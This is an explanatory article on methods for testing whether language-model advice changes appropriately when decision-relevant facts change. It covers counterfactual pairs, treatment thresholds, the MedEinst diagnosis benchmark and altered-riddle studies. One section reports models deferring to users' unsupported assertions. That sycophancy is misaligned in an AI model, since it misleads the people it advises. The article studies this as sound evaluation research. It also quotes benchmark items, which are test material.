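# Measuring whether language-model advice responds to the situation described

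## What it means for advice to respond to a situation

People ask large language models for advice on health, money, work and relationships, and good advice on these subjects depends on the facts of the case. A model should therefore change its recommendation when a change in the facts affects what the person ought to do, and keep it otherwise. Researchers test for both, usually by giving a model two or more versions of one case and comparing the answers.

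Suppose someone who has stabbed their foot with a muddy garden fork asks a model whether to get a tetanus shot. They completed the initial course of tetanus vaccines and had their most recent dose three years ago. A second version of the message is identical except that the most recent dose was eight years ago. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Clinical Guidance for Wound Management to Prevent Tetanus* recommends a new dose for a dirty or major wound if the last one was five or more years ago, so the model should recommend a shot only in the second version.

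If the injury is instead a shallow nick from a clean kitchen knife, the right answer is that no shot is needed in either version, because the CDC sets the cut-off for clean and minor wounds at ten years. The edit is the same as before, from three years to eight, but the advice should not change. A model that recommended the shot whenever the number was larger would pass the garden-fork test but fail this one.

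### Responding too little and too much

A *decision-relevant fact* is a fact about the situation that changes which recommendation is best. Whether a fact qualifies depends on the rest of the case, as with the eight years above. A fact can be on topic without being decision-relevant. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, give the example of a user who wants the cheapest hotel that has free cancellation and is within a ten-minute walk of a station. The assistant finds a review praising the lobby of a cheaper hotel without free cancellation. The review is about one of the hotels being compared, but it gives the user no reason to book that hotel, which still lacks free cancellation.

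The *default recommendation* is what a model advises when the user has said little or nothing about the situation. Human doctors have defaults too, and a sensible one suits most of the people who ask. *Prior dominance* occurs when a model keeps its default despite facts that call for different advice. For example, Levina's *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* reported in March 2026 that leading models picked the same fashionable business strategies across thousands of simulations, almost regardless of the context in the prompt. An unchanged answer alone is weaker evidence of prior dominance. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that language models grading material for safety kept their verdicts on most samples after receiving new information, but some of that information was irrelevant, so the models were right not to change their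 verdicts in response to it.

*Under-response*, a broader term than prior dominance, means that advice changes less than a relevant fact warrants. The two are nearly equivalent for yes-or-no questions but can differ when the advice is a quantity. For example, a model might raise the recommended share of stocks in a portfolio from 50% to 52% for a client whose circumstances justify 70%. This is under-response but not strictly prior dominance, because the model moved from its default, though too little to help the client much.

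*Over-response* covers two different faults. Advice may change more than a relevant fact warrants, or it may change because of a detail that should not matter. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested the second fault on seven models, from the older GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They described the same probability either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of not succeeding. The recommendation category (yes, no or uncertain) changed in 32.4% of the comparisons. The fault is real but milder than that figure suggests, because almost all of the changes were into or out of "uncertain", and only 0.63% of comparisons switched between yes and no.

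Some changes in advice have nothing to do with the facts, because language models usually sample from many possible continuations and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Anyone attributing a change in advice to a change in the facts has to know the size of this *random variation*. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, measured it for seven models released by five companies, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When they sent the same client description twice, the recommended stock share differed by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When they replaced the client's answer to a question about financial risk with the one the same client gave two years later, the share moved by 10 to 16 points, so random variation explains little of that change.

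### When the advice should stay where it is

A fact can be good evidence and still leave the best advice unchanged. In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) ties the doctor's choice to the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below one threshold, treat without further tests above a higher one, and test in between. Evidence that shifts the probability without moving it across a threshold therefore doesn't change the choice. If no further test is available, there is only one threshold, above which the doctor should treat.

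The height of that threshold follows from what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability of disease, *B* the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and *H* the net harm of treating a patient who does not. Treatment gains *B* with probability *p* and costs *H* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile on balance when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*. Solving for *p* gives the formula that Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate from the earlier work:

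treatment threshold = 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*)

If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%.

Before a doctor learns anything specific about a patient, the patient has a prior probability of disease, say 2%. The strength of a symptom or test result as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the finding occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter of *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, gives the rule for combining the two numbers. The doctor converts the probability to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. A prior of 2% is odds of about 0.0204.

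| What the doctor learns | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards | Advice at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | 0.020 | 2% | Do not treat |
| A moderate finding | 5 | 0.102 | 9% | Do not treat |
| A strong finding | 20 | 0.408 | 29% | Treat |
| Two independent moderate findings | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.510 | 34% | Treat |

The moderate finding makes the disease more than four times as likely but should not change the advice, because a single finding needs a likelihood ratio above 12.25 to raise this patient's probability of disease above the 20% threshold. A researcher who counted the unchanged answer as a failure would be penalising correct advice.

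According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a patient with typical angina (chest pain closely linked to exertion) has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would begin treatment even at 76%, so neither result would change their decision to treat.

In the last row of the table, each moderate finding alone should leave the advice unchanged, but the two together should reverse it. A model could therefore pass every test that changes just one of these findings and still fail to reverse its advice when both are present. The multiplication assumes that the findings are independent of each other, given whether the patient has the disease.

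The threshold also varies. For a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, the same chapter reports that many physicians would start treatment at a probability of only 5 to 10% if the patient could not safely have the definitive test. Treating at 9% is then defensible. The patient's priorities matter too, and Djulbegovic and colleagues include them in their version of the model. Suppose the patient in the table dreads the side effects and counts the harm of needless treatment double. The benefit is then twice the harm, the threshold rises to 33%, and the strong finding, at 29%, no longer justifies treatment. Because preferences, like symptoms, can change the decision, a researcher who wants a test with a clear right answer has to state them in the case or choose facts so far past any plausible threshold that nobody would dispute the answer.

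An unchanged recommendation is also ambiguous because a model that still advises against treatment may have taken the moderate finding into account and correctly judged that 9% is too low, or it may have ignored the finding. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that counting changed answers can miss real changes in a model's probabilities. If the probability for "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the count stays at zero because the answer is still yes. To distinguish the two possibilities, a researcher can ask for the probability as well as the advice, or can add the strong finding and see whether the advice changes.

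Much advice has no threshold at which the answer switches. For example, the share of savings to hold in stocks can take any value, so a small change in a relevant fact normally warrants a small change in the recommended share. How large that change should be is harder to settle than whether to treat a patient, because competent advisers disagree about it.

### Wrong knowledge and flattery

A model can give bad advice for reasons unrelated to how it uses the facts in the prompt. Factual error is the reason most often confused with a failure to use those facts. For example, a model might wrongly apply the ten-year cut-off for tetanus shots to every wound. In the garden-fork case, it would advise against a shot whether the last dose was three or eight years ago. A model that ignores vaccination dates would give the same answers if it always advised against a shot. If the last dose was twelve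 years ago, the first model would recommend a shot and the second still would not. The first model needs the correct rule, while the second needs to apply a rule it may already have.

*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) makes the same separation for shopping. It defines a good recommendation as one that meets all the user's firm requirements, gets the facts about the product right, and strikes a reasonable balance among the user's other preferences. In its example, a parent needs a car with at least six seats for no more than $20,000. A model might wrongly believe that a certain five-seat car has six seats, which is a factual error. Or it might record the six-seat requirement correctly but then search for cars with five seats. In the second case, the model's knowledge of cars is correct, but it fails to apply the user's requirement. The paper lists 19 such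 points of failure and the evidence needed to diagnose each.

They also checked how often car recommendations broke an explicit requirement about drivetrain or transmission. Among 3,129 answers from seven models, they confirmed 34 violations, half of them from one small model, Mistral-14B, and none from GPT-5 or Claude Opus. This low count is only limited reassurance, because they could determine whether the answer met the requirement in only 390 cases. An explicit requirement is also easier to respond to than a detail such as a vaccination date or chest pain on exertion, where the model has to work out what the detail implies.

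Flattery, which researchers call *sycophancy*, is harder to separate from responsiveness, because in both cases the model changes its answer after the user says something. Advice should depend on facts about the situation, such as "My last shot was eight years ago", but give little weight to an opinion such as "I'm pretty sure I don't need one" unless the user has grounds for it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defines factual sycophancy as giving a user's assertion more weight than its evidence warrants. Under this definition, whether a change of answer is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be true, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported hunch is sometimes right.

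Their experiments suggest that deferring to the user and following a trustworthy source are closely linked. They gave four models multiple-choice questions together with a claim that favoured a different answer from the model's own, and attributed the claim either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the claim came from the trustworthy source, Opus 5 adopted the answer 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. The suggested answer was correct for half of the questions, so measuring only deference to the user would make Opus 5 look like a better adviser than it is. Instructions and other methods that made a model defer less to the user also made it less willing to follow the source, with correlations of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for two smaller open ones.

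A low sycophancy score may therefore reflect either good judgement or stubbornness, and the score does not distinguish them. The difference matters a lot for an adviser because a stubborn model will also under-respond to the facts of the case. These were quiz questions rather than requests for advice, so the exact percentages may not carry over. Even so, anyone who reports how well a model resists a user's opinions should probably also report how readily it takes up a user's facts.

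### Why a high average score can hide the fault

Most tests of a model's knowledge report average accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. Prior dominance has little effect on that number. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases. In 900 typical cases the default recommendation is correct, and in the other 100 some fact makes a different recommendation correct. An adviser that always gives the default, without reading the case, scores 90%.

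An evaluator can write a twin for each of the 100 unusual cases in which the decisive fact has its ordinary value, so that the default becomes correct. Each case and its twin form a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of one case that differ in a single chosen fact. An adviser passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. The adviser that always gives the default is right about every twin but wrong about every unusual case, so it passes none of the 100 pairs.

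An adviser that reads the facts but errs at random in one case out of ten also averages about 90% accuracy on the 1,000 cases. If its errors are independent, it passes about 81 of the 100 pairs (0.9 × 0.9). Two advisers with the same average accuracy can therefore score 0% and about 81% when each pair is marked as a unit. The benchmark *MedEinst* (2026) already uses this kind of *pair scoring* for medical diagnosis.

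The average also depends on which cases are in the test. If 990 of the thousand cases were typical, the adviser that reads nothing would score 99%. The people it fails have the most to gain from individual advice, since the others could have followed a leaflet. However, pair scoring doesn't measure how common the unusual cases are among real users, and an organisation also needs that figure to work out how many people a model will misadvise.

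### Where the tests come from

Researchers in natural language processing developed both kinds of test in 2020, before chat assistants were widely used. They were worried about programs that scored well on standard test sets for the wrong reasons.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a testing method called CheckList. It includes an *invariance test*, in which the tester makes a change that should not affect the output and checks that the output stays the same, and a *directional expectation test*, in which the change should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, when a program rates the sentiment of tweets about airlines, swapping one place name for another should not change the rating, and adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet should not make the rating more positive. In November 2019, Google's commercial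 sentiment service failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase.

Those failure rates are now only of historical interest, but the idea behind the tests has lasted. Ribeiro and colleagues took it from *metamorphic testing* in software engineering, where a tester who doesn't know the correct output checks the relation between two outputs instead. This suits advice well because experts may disagree about the ideal portfolio for a 40-year-old teacher and still agree that it should not depend on her first name. Many would also agree that it should be more cautious if she needs the money next year.

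*Contrast sets* address a different concern, which is also the reason for the 900 typical cases. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) argued that test sets have systematic gaps that let a program do well with a crude rule. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear where the first sentence implies the second, so a program can exploit that pattern without understanding either sentence. They had experts make small edits to existing test items that usually change the right answer, such as turning "two dogs" into "three dogs" in the description of a photograph. A program is *consistent* on a contrast set only if it gets every item in the set right, which extends pair scoring to larger groups. On contrast sets for ten standard datasets, the best programs of the time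 scored up to 25% lower than on the original tests.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledged a limit that applies to every test of this kind. A failure shows that a program goes wrong near a particular case, but the program could pass and still get untested neighbouring cases wrong.

### Which question each kind of study can answer

Counterfactual pairs suit the narrowest question, which is whether changing one fact changes the recommendation, and to the right answer. The usual summary is the *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the answer changes. Because any edit to a fact also changes the wording, Yang and colleagues compare the flip rate with that of *control edits*, which reword the text but keep its meaning. Even a flip rate well above that baseline shows only that the model is sensitive to the fact. It takes a separate judgement to decide whether the model should be, and in medicine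 that judgement might rest on a treatment threshold.

To find out whether advice changes when it shouldn't, researchers add or alter a detail that gives no reason to change it. Zheng and colleagues use some tasks in which either choice is defensible and others in which the user's stated requirements leave one correct option. A shift in the first kind of task shows that the detail influenced the advice, but they can call the shift an error only in the second kind.

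Neither design shows how much each of a dozen facts affects a model's advice relative to the others. Researchers measure this with *sensitivity analysis*, in which they systematically vary every fact in a profile and estimate how much each one changes the output. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) did this with 1,000 invented investment clients and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4). They argue that the method needs no agreed correct portfolio, because a rule that depends almost entirely on one fact is inadequate whatever the correct portfolio is. The argument is sound, and the method can expose advice that neglects most of a client's circumstances, but a model that responds equally to every fact could still recommend the wrong investments.

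People describe themselves differently from one occasion to the next, and retesting the same client addresses this problem. Bakshi and colleagues give a model the answers a real person gave on two occasions and directly measure how much its advice changes between them. To say that the advice changes too much, they also need an estimate of how reliable such answers are. They do not claim to have measured whether clients end up worse off.

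The natural way to discover a model's default advice is to compare what it recommends across many situations. If it recommends the same strategy to a struggling retailer, a growing software firm, and hundreds of other companies, the pattern is hard to miss, but it would not be visible in a single conversation. The comparison does not show which fact should have changed the advice in any one case, and some of the companies may have needed the strategy.

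## Changing one decisive fact in a case

Counterfactual pairs are most useful where a single fact can settle the answer, and medical diagnosis has many such facts. *MedEinst*, published in January 2026, contains 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. One pair describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a racing heart and low blood oxygen. A relative has had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the original version, the man has also had one before, and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the edited version, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can break off and lodge in the lung, and the correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism. The two texts are otherwise identical.

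The benchmark is named after the *Einstellung effect*, psychologists' term for a habit of thought that stops someone noticing that a familiar method no longer fits the problem. A model shows the effect if it diagnoses the original case correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the edited one. This is prior dominance in diagnosis, but not necessarily in advice. The young man needs emergency care at once in both versions, so a model that named the wrong disease in the second could still send him to the right place. The error would harm him later, when he needed an anti-clotting drug rather than a tube to drain air from his chest.

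### How the researchers built the pairs

They began with 226,814 records from DDXPlus, a public dataset of synthetic patients that lists possible diagnoses and their probabilities for each patient. They kept a record only if the probabilities of the true diagnosis and its closest competitor differed by less than 0.5%. With the two so close, choosing between them depends on the details of the case rather than on knowing which disease is more common. A language model then rewrote each remaining record as a first-person patient account.

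The edit took three prompts. The first listed the typical symptoms of both diseases and told a model to find the one phrase in the account that pointed most strongly to the original diagnosis and not to the competitor. The second had it choose a similarly serious finding from the competitor's list. The third had it rewrite only the sentence containing the phrase. In the young man's case, the edit replaced his earlier collapsed lung with an earlier clot but left his relative's collapsed lung in place as a distraction.

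Three judge models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read each edited case, and a pair went into the benchmark if at least two of them judged that the text supported the intended diagnosis. Four physicians checked a sample of 1,500 pairs against seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether both versions were plausible and whether the edit was minimal. They passed 96.1% of the pairs and mostly agreed (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

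These checks are good at catching incoherent cases, but they are weaker evidence that the new diagnosis is the best one. The judges were told to check only whether the text made it "plausible and likely", which can be true of two diseases at once. A past clot makes an embolism more probable, but it doesn't rule out a collapsed lung in a young smoker with a family history of the condition. Some answers counted as wrong may be defensible, though it is hard to know how many without scores from doctors who diagnosed the same cases unaided.

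### GPT-5's results in full

The researchers calculated three numbers for each model. *Baseline accuracy* is the share of original cases that the model diagnoses correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share of pairs in which it diagnoses both versions correctly, which is the same as pair scoring. The *bias trap rate* is the share of pairs in which the model repeats the original diagnosis for the edited case, counting only pairs whose original case it diagnosed correctly.

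GPT-5 diagnosed 54.30% of the originals correctly, or about 2,923 of the 5,383. Its bias trap rate was 51.87%, so it repeated the old diagnosis in about 1,516 of the corresponding pairs, or 28% of the whole benchmark (0.5430 × 0.5187 = 0.282). It got both versions right in about 849 pairs, or 15.78% of the total. In the remaining 557 or so pairs whose original it solved, about 10% of the total, it gave the edited case a new answer that was also wrong.

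The table gives the same figures for some of the models. The last column is robust accuracy divided by baseline accuracy, or how often a model that correctly diagnosed the original case also correctly diagnosed its twin.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Robust accuracy | Bias trap rate | Twin also correct, among solved originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 20% |
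| Kimi K2 | 47.8% | 12.5% | 47.1% | 26% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 11.4% | 43.3% | 28% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 3.2% | 36.7% | 21% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a clearly lower bias trap rate than GPT-5, but after solving an original, each model solved the twin about 29% of the time. Claude gave up the old diagnosis more often, but it also chose a third disease more often. Lingshu-7B had the lowest bias trap rate of any model tested on its own, yet it got both versions right in only 3.2% of pairs. A low rate can evidently come from erratic answers as well as from good use of the evidence, and the benchmark has no control edits to measure how many answers would change after rewording alone.

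All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading companies have since replaced theirs. The percentages describe that generation.

### Whether the models noticed the changed fact

To find out why models failed, the researchers examined the reasoning that GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote before answering. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, the reasoning never mentioned the changed fact, a failure they call blindness. In 43% GPT-5 mentioned the fact but did too little with it, and in 22% it explained the fact away, for example by inventing a mechanism that made it fit the old diagnosis. (The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the cases in which the model acknowledged the fact. Since the three add up to about 100%, they are more likely shares of all the errors.)

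If that reading is right, GPT-5 registered the decisive fact in most of the cases it got wrong but gave it too little weight. An instruction to list every finding before answering would address only the errors in which it missed the fact, a little over a third of the total.

The error classification is less reliable than the accuracy figures. GPT-5 sorted the errors, including its own, and human experts checked only a subset, though they largely agreed with its labels. Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of what influenced an answer. A fact missing from the text may have had some influence, but too little to change the diagnosis.

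### Do stronger models have stronger priors?

Of the models tested on their own, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most original cases, and both had bias trap rates above 50%. *MedEinst* generalizes from this result under the label "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". It argues that a more capable model has learned the usual patterns of disease so well that it becomes overconfident in its first guess and less able to abandon it. If that were true, prior dominance would get worse as models improved.

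The paper's results give the claim little support. Four smaller models also had bias trap rates above 50%, and Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model of modest size, had the highest rate of all, 66.1%. Within the Qwen3 family, the rate fell with size, from 54.2% at 14 billion parameters to 43.5% at 32 billion and 43.3% at 235 billion. Across the 15 models tested on their own, the correlation between baseline accuracy and bias trap rate is about 0.49. It drops to about 0.26 without the two smallest medical models, which solved fewer than 15% of the originals. The conclusion rests on two models, and one of them, GPT-5, also had the highest robust accuracy of the 15.

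The benchmark is a poor test of the effect of a strong prior because its filter for nearly tied diagnoses removed the cases where one disease is far more probable than another before the decisive fact is known. A strong prior does the most damage in those cases. The filter also makes the bias trap rate harder to interpret. The rate covers a different set of pairs for each model, because it includes only pairs whose original case the model solved. When two diagnoses are almost tied, those tend to be cases where the model already leaned towards the original disease. The rate therefore probably overstates how often the model would keep a diagnosis in general after the decisive fact changes.

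Using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges is a less serious problem than it seems. The benchmark excluded any pair whose edited case both models rejected, so the judging should have raised their scores if it had any effect, and it can't easily explain their high bias trap rates. However, it makes comparisons with Claude or Kimi less fair, because those models weren't used to select cases.

A better way to test how priors influence the models is to hold the evidence fixed and change the prior. In October 2026, Zeng and Zhang did this with records of intensive-care patients in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves*. When they raised the prior risk from 10% to 90% and left the current evidence alone, the models' estimates rose by 26.2 percentage points. This shows that priors influence the models, but not that the influence is too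 strong. If two patients have prior risks of 10% and 90%, and both have a finding with a likelihood ratio of 5, their risks should become about 36% and 98%, a gap of 62 points. A gap of 26 points would be right if the evidence were very strong, and too small otherwise.

Zeng and Zhang's other experiment is clearer evidence of a fault. With the earlier assessment held fixed, the models responded more to signs that a patient's breathing was getting worse than to matched signs that it was improving. The difference persisted for moderate and strong evidence after Zeng and Zhang adjusted for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall. An adviser with this fault would be slower to withdraw a warning than to give one, which may be tolerable in an emergency but is still under-response to good news. Changing the prompt did not make the models update reliably.

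### A procedure that forces the comparison

*MedEinst* also presents a remedy, ECR-Agent, which takes a language model through a fixed series of steps. The model first names five candidate diagnoses and, separately, lists the patient's reported findings, marking each as present, absent or not mentioned. The program then searches medical databases for findings that would distinguish the candidates. For each candidate, it works out what else the patient should have if that diagnosis were correct, and counts any missing finding against it. Before the test, the program worked through 853 practice cases while GPT-5 corrected its mistakes, and stored the successful reasoning for later use.

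The researchers ran ECR-Agent on Qwen3-32B and compared it with the same model alone and with MDAgent, an existing system in which several copies of a model debate a case in different roles.

| Set-up, all using Qwen3-32B | Baseline accuracy | Robust accuracy | Bias trap rate | Twin also correct, among solved originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 29% |
| MDAgent | 29.7% | 10.3% | 40.3% | 35% |
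| ECR-Agent without practice cases | 55.5% | 19.9% | 38.3% | 36% |
| ECR-Agent in full | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% | 35% |

Robust accuracy doubled, which put a fairly small open model well ahead of GPT-5, but most of the gain came from solving more of the originals. When the full system solved an original, it also solved the twin 35% of the time, compared with 29% for the model alone. The practice cases raised baseline accuracy by 14 points but did not improve this success rate on twins.

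The whole gain may also not carry over to other patients, because the practice cases came from the training portion of the same benchmark. They covered the same diseases in the same style, and the researchers had made them by the same procedure. The models that ECR-Agent beat had no such practice. Its score of 69.5% on original cases chosen because two diagnoses were nearly tied suggests that the system had learned something about the dataset as well as about medicine. The version without practice cases is the fairer comparison, and its improvement is still worthwhile. Even the full system repeated the old diagnosis in a third of the pairs whose original case it had solved.

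### Changing a vital sign in a hospital note

Many medical judgements are estimates, and a model can under-respond by changing an estimate too little or in the wrong direction. Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, tested this with 1,001 admission notes for intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They changed one detail at a time, for example raising a heart rate from a normal 89 beats per minute to a high 120, and had eight models predict whether the patient would die in hospital and how long the intensive-care stay would last. The models, all released in 2024 or 2025, included Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1-mini.

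Each model received every patient's case in two forms, the full note and a short template with only demographic details and vital signs. The figures below are averages over the eight models. "Expected direction" means that the estimate rose when the vital sign became more abnormal and fell when it became less abnormal. Random guessing would produce the expected direction about half the time.

| Prediction | Form of the note | Flip rate | Moved in the expected direction |
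|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Full note | 4.4% | 67.1% |
| Death in hospital | Template | 21.9% | 87.9% |
| Length of stay | Full note | 3.4% | 65.2% |
| Length of stay | Template | 29.0% | 81.0% |

A low flip rate can be reasonable here, since only 7% of the patients died and one abnormal reading should rarely change a prediction from survival to death. The flip rate can mislead on its own, as GPT-OSS-120B's results show. On the templates, its mortality prediction flipped in just 1.6% of cases, but the underlying probability moved the expected way in 82.4%. Its length-of-stay prediction flipped in 27.2% of cases but moved the expected way in only 51.2%, about what chance would produce.

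The gap between templates and full notes matters more for advice. Models that responded sensibly to a vital sign in a short list responded much less to it in a page of ordinary clinical prose. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suspect that the other information dilutes the effect of the number. People who ask for advice usually write something closer to a full note, with the decisive fact in the middle of a story, so a test that uses tidy lists of facts may overstate how well a model responds to what they write.

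Part of the gap may be justified, though. If a note describes an otherwise stable patient, a careful reader has some reason to discount a single alarming number. The definition of the expected direction is also crude. It treats readings that are too high and too low as equally bad, and it counts a systolic blood pressure of 125 as worse than one of 110. A model that did not predict a lower chance of survival at 125 might well be right.

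### Asking the model to write the second version

A model that can identify which fact a decision depends on should also be able to describe what change to the case would alter the decision. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi tested this in *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (September 2026). They gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. After a model answered, they picked another answer option and asked the model for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct. The model then answered its own revised question.

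In one case, the correct first dose of heparin, an anti-clotting drug, was 1,500 units for a man weighing 50 kg. The model had to change one fact so that the correct dose became 3,000 units. MedGemma 27B correctly changed the weight to 100 kg, since the dose is proportional to weight. GPT-4o mini was less successful with a 24-year-old man whose symptoms pointed to Crohn's disease. It changed the patient's sex to female, which had no bearing on the question, and then gave the same answer as before.

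Of the 900 attempts, 228 (25.3%) succeeded. MedGemma succeeded 63.3% of the time, and no other model exceeded about 25%. Accuracy on the original questions predicted success poorly. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 81.6% of them correctly but produced a valid change only 10.0% of the time. In 57.3% of the failures, the model's answer did not move to the target after the change. In another 26.0%, the model altered more of the case than it needed to, and in most of the rest, it asserted the new answer without changing the facts.

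The 25.3% doesn't measure how often these models understand what matters in a case, because the target was just the first option that differed from the model's answer, and some exam options are so far-fetched that no small change could make them correct. When the answer stayed the same, the model may have proposed an insufficient change, or it may have proposed a sufficient one and then failed to respond to it. The second would be prior dominance, but the test can't distinguish the two. No clinician checked the results. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, judged the plausibility of 837 of the 900 changes.

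### Familiar problems with the catch removed

Another way to provoke a default answer is to write a case that resembles a famous one but changes the detail that made it famous. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice medical questions with this aim for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner and shows signs that would normally suggest bleeding in the brain, but the question states that the patient has no brain. In another, a doubtful blood pressure reading comes from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 recommended remeasuring the pressure on the forehead with a special cuff, but no such cuff exists.

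The best models, from 2024 and early 2025, scored between 48% and 52%, while five physicians averaged 66%. The difference was statistically significant, but the physicians also found the questions hard. Most of them answered incorrectly on 20 of the 100 questions, and DeepSeek-R1 got about half of those 20 right. Kim and colleagues chose material that a new medical graduate should know, to rule out ignorance as the cause of the errors. However, the test has no unedited versions of the questions for comparison, so a wrong answer could still reflect confusion about a bizarre scenario rather than reliance on a familiar one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the test measures the Einstellung effect specifically.

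Altered ethics cases are closer to what people actually seek advice about. In a well-known dilemma, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs to survive, and the usual recommendation is to override them. A July 2025 press release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system, describes a test in which researchers there and in Israel rewrote the case so that the parents had already consented. Many of the models they tested still recommended overriding the parents' refusal. This is a clear example of prior dominance, because the models responded to an objection that nobody in the case had made. The release gives no error rates, so it is unclear how common the failure was.

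In an old puzzle, a boy and his father are in an accident, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy because "he's my son". The solution is that the surgeon is his mother. The same researchers rewrote the puzzle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, and some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) is the best source of numbers on more recent models. The researchers took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday comes three days after Friday. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

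The models solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, they gave a clever reinterpretation that the question did not need. A group of 100 people solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. Models also did worse on an altered riddle when they had memorised the original more thoroughly, which suggests that such defaults may come partly from memorisation.

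Some of the altered riddles are slightly unfair. Like the cowboy one, they still end with "How is this possible?" or something similar, which implies that something needs explaining, so a reader could reasonably suspect a catch. Most people were not misled, and neither was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took the large majority of the altered riddles literally. Each of the other eight models answered more than a third of them as if they contained a trick. Such large differences between models of similar age are a good reason not to treat the fault as a fixed property of the technology.

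Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without the extended-reasoning mode that many of them offer, and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Longer reasoning might help a model account for Monday being three days after Friday, but it probably wouldn't fix the problem by itself. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers, and on *MedEinst* it still repeated the old diagnosis in 46% of the pairs where it had solved the original case.

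## Telling a response to the fact from general instability

When a researcher edits one fact and the advice changes, the cause may be the new wording rather than the fact. *perturber* (2026) lists a dozen cases in which a correct answer became wrong after an edit that didn't change the meaning. Some of these edits were as small as a doubled space.

Some edits also change several facts at once. Changing a patient's gender often means changing the first name, which has its own associations. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, therefore tests the two separately. One edit changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and another changes Keisha to Aaliyah but keeps the gender.

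*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) used deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, and attributed shifts in urgency ratings to an added phrase about the patient's background. Deterministic decoding largely rules out chance differences between runs, but it can't show whether the meaning of the phrase mattered or whether any extra sentence in the same place would have moved the rating.

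### Comparing the edit with harmless edits

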